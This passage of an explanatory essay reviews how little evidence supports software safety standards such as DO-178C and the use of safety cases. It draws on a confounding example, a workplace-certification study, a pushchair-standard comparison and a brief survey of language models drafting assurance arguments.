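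The larger studies need cooperation from industry. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect companies' fault data, remove identifying details and pass the data to researchers. Companies could also let their engineers volunteer for experiments, since results from students may not apply to professionals. Graydon and Holloway also want standards committees to state in testable terms what their standards are supposed to achieve.

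### What the accident record can show

DO-178's defenders usually cite the safety record. Rushby (2016) knew of no aircraft incidents caused by mistakes in implementing software, though he knew of several caused by faulty requirements. But in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby concedes, like Holloway, that "we don't really know why DO-178C works".

Graydon and Holloway's main objection is that the same careful companies may both follow standards and build safe systems. To see how misleading this could be, suppose that there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. The careful ones have one dangerous fault per million hours and the careless ones have ten, and following the standard makes no difference to either. If 90 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones follow it, the average rates are:

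- **With the standard:** (90 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 1.9 faults per million hours
- **Without it:** (10 × 1 + 90 × 10) / 100 = 9.1 faults per million hours

The standard would appear to prevent nearly 80% of faults while in fact preventing none.

They add that nobody has properly measured even this correlation. Serious accidents are rare, companies have worked to different editions of the standard, and some assessors are said to be lenient. A standard that suited older aircraft may also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

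Researchers can sometimes separate the two effects when accidents are common. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from American workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed over time in each group. They estimated that certification itself reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and by 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

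This is better evidence than anyone has for the software standards, and it shows that requirements for procedures can reduce harm. But it covers everyday injuries in American workplaces, and the effect may differ elsewhere. Matching also cannot rule out every hidden difference, such as a new manager who sought certification and improved safety in other ways at the same time. Airliner software causes too few accidents for a similar study, though researchers could count faults instead if companies released the data.

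### Can an assessor judge compliance?

A study of whether compliance helps also needs a reliable way to tell who has complied. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, considered more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any was effective. They were more worried that the wording generally made it impossible to tell whether a standard was effective.

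They compared the software standard 00-55 with BS 4792, the British safety standard for pushchairs, by sorting the requirements of each according to their subject:

| Subject of the requirement | Pushchairs | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The development process | 0 | 88 |
| The people and tools | 0 | 13 |
| Internal features of the product and its documents | 17 | 14 |
| How the product performs in use | 11 | 0 |
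| Total | 28 | 115 |

An assessor can check all 28 pushchair requirements objectively, and 11 of them directly concern how the pushchair performs. But an assessor could confirm that a developer had met all 115 requirements in 00-55 without learning how safely the software behaves.

A draft of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a program was readable. Fenton and Neil offer several replacements. The standard could require one comment line for every four non-comment lines, and at most 1,000 lines in each module. Or it could require an independent review by someone with a computing degree and five years' experience of technical editing. The reviewer would spend at least three hours on each module and score it from 0 to 4, with 3 as the pass mark.

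An assessor could check compliance with either version objectively, but a programmer could satisfy the first with useless comments, and the reviewer's score in the second is still an opinion. Fenton and Neil accept this, and distinguish between making a requirement objective, making compliance with it objective, and showing that a compliant product is safe. Their rewording makes only compliance objective, but that would at least let researchers compare projects that complied with ones that did not.

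They also thought whole standards were too large to evaluate. They proposed dividing them into "ministandards", each covering one subject such as testing or maintenance, and measuring the benefit and cost of each, and how fully developers complied with it. Graydon and Holloway warn that adding these results together may not give the effect of the whole standard, because one technique may work only in combination with another.

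The comparison between software and pushchairs is somewhat unfair. Everyone knows what a pushchair is for, so a laboratory can imitate how parents use it. Fenton and Neil recognise this difference and suggest separate standards for familiar types of software. They compare a single standard for all software to one for all forms of transport, which would have to set the same kinds of requirements for bicycles and ships.

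### The evidence for safety cases

Safety cases were supposed to avoid some of these problems by making developers argue directly that a system is safe. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the method's value poor and find that most of it comes from interviews, descriptions of individual projects and plausible reasoning. They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to understate the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends the method for advanced AI models, also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for it, though practitioners mostly consider it effective.

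The benefit of safety cases is hard to show, partly for the same reasons as for other standards. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that accidents are rare in the industries that use safety cases, and that those industries prepare them in different ways. Companies also rarely publish their cases, and few would pay for two teams to assure the same system by different methods so that researchers could compare the results.

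Habli and colleagues think the useful comparison is between a safety case and whatever else the company could have done. Asking whether safety cases have any effect is pointless, in their view, because a safety case at least uses up money and attention that could have gone to other safety work. They also want researchers to specify how a safety case is supposed to help. For example, writing the argument might help engineers understand their system better. If so, software that writes the argument for them could remove that benefit.

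Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing three ways to assure aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to assess the engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events involving the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might add little for a conventional wheel-braking system but reduce accidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit the study would be expensive and recommend starting with detailed observation of real projects.

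Nobody appears to have carried out such a comparison, but researchers are already proposing to automate work on safety cases. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) surveyed 14 publications on using language models for these and similar arguments. Seven proposed having a model write all or part of the argument, and six proposed having it look for objections. Only eight described any test of whether this worked, and some of those tests only covered the model's knowledge of the notations that engineers use to draw the arguments.
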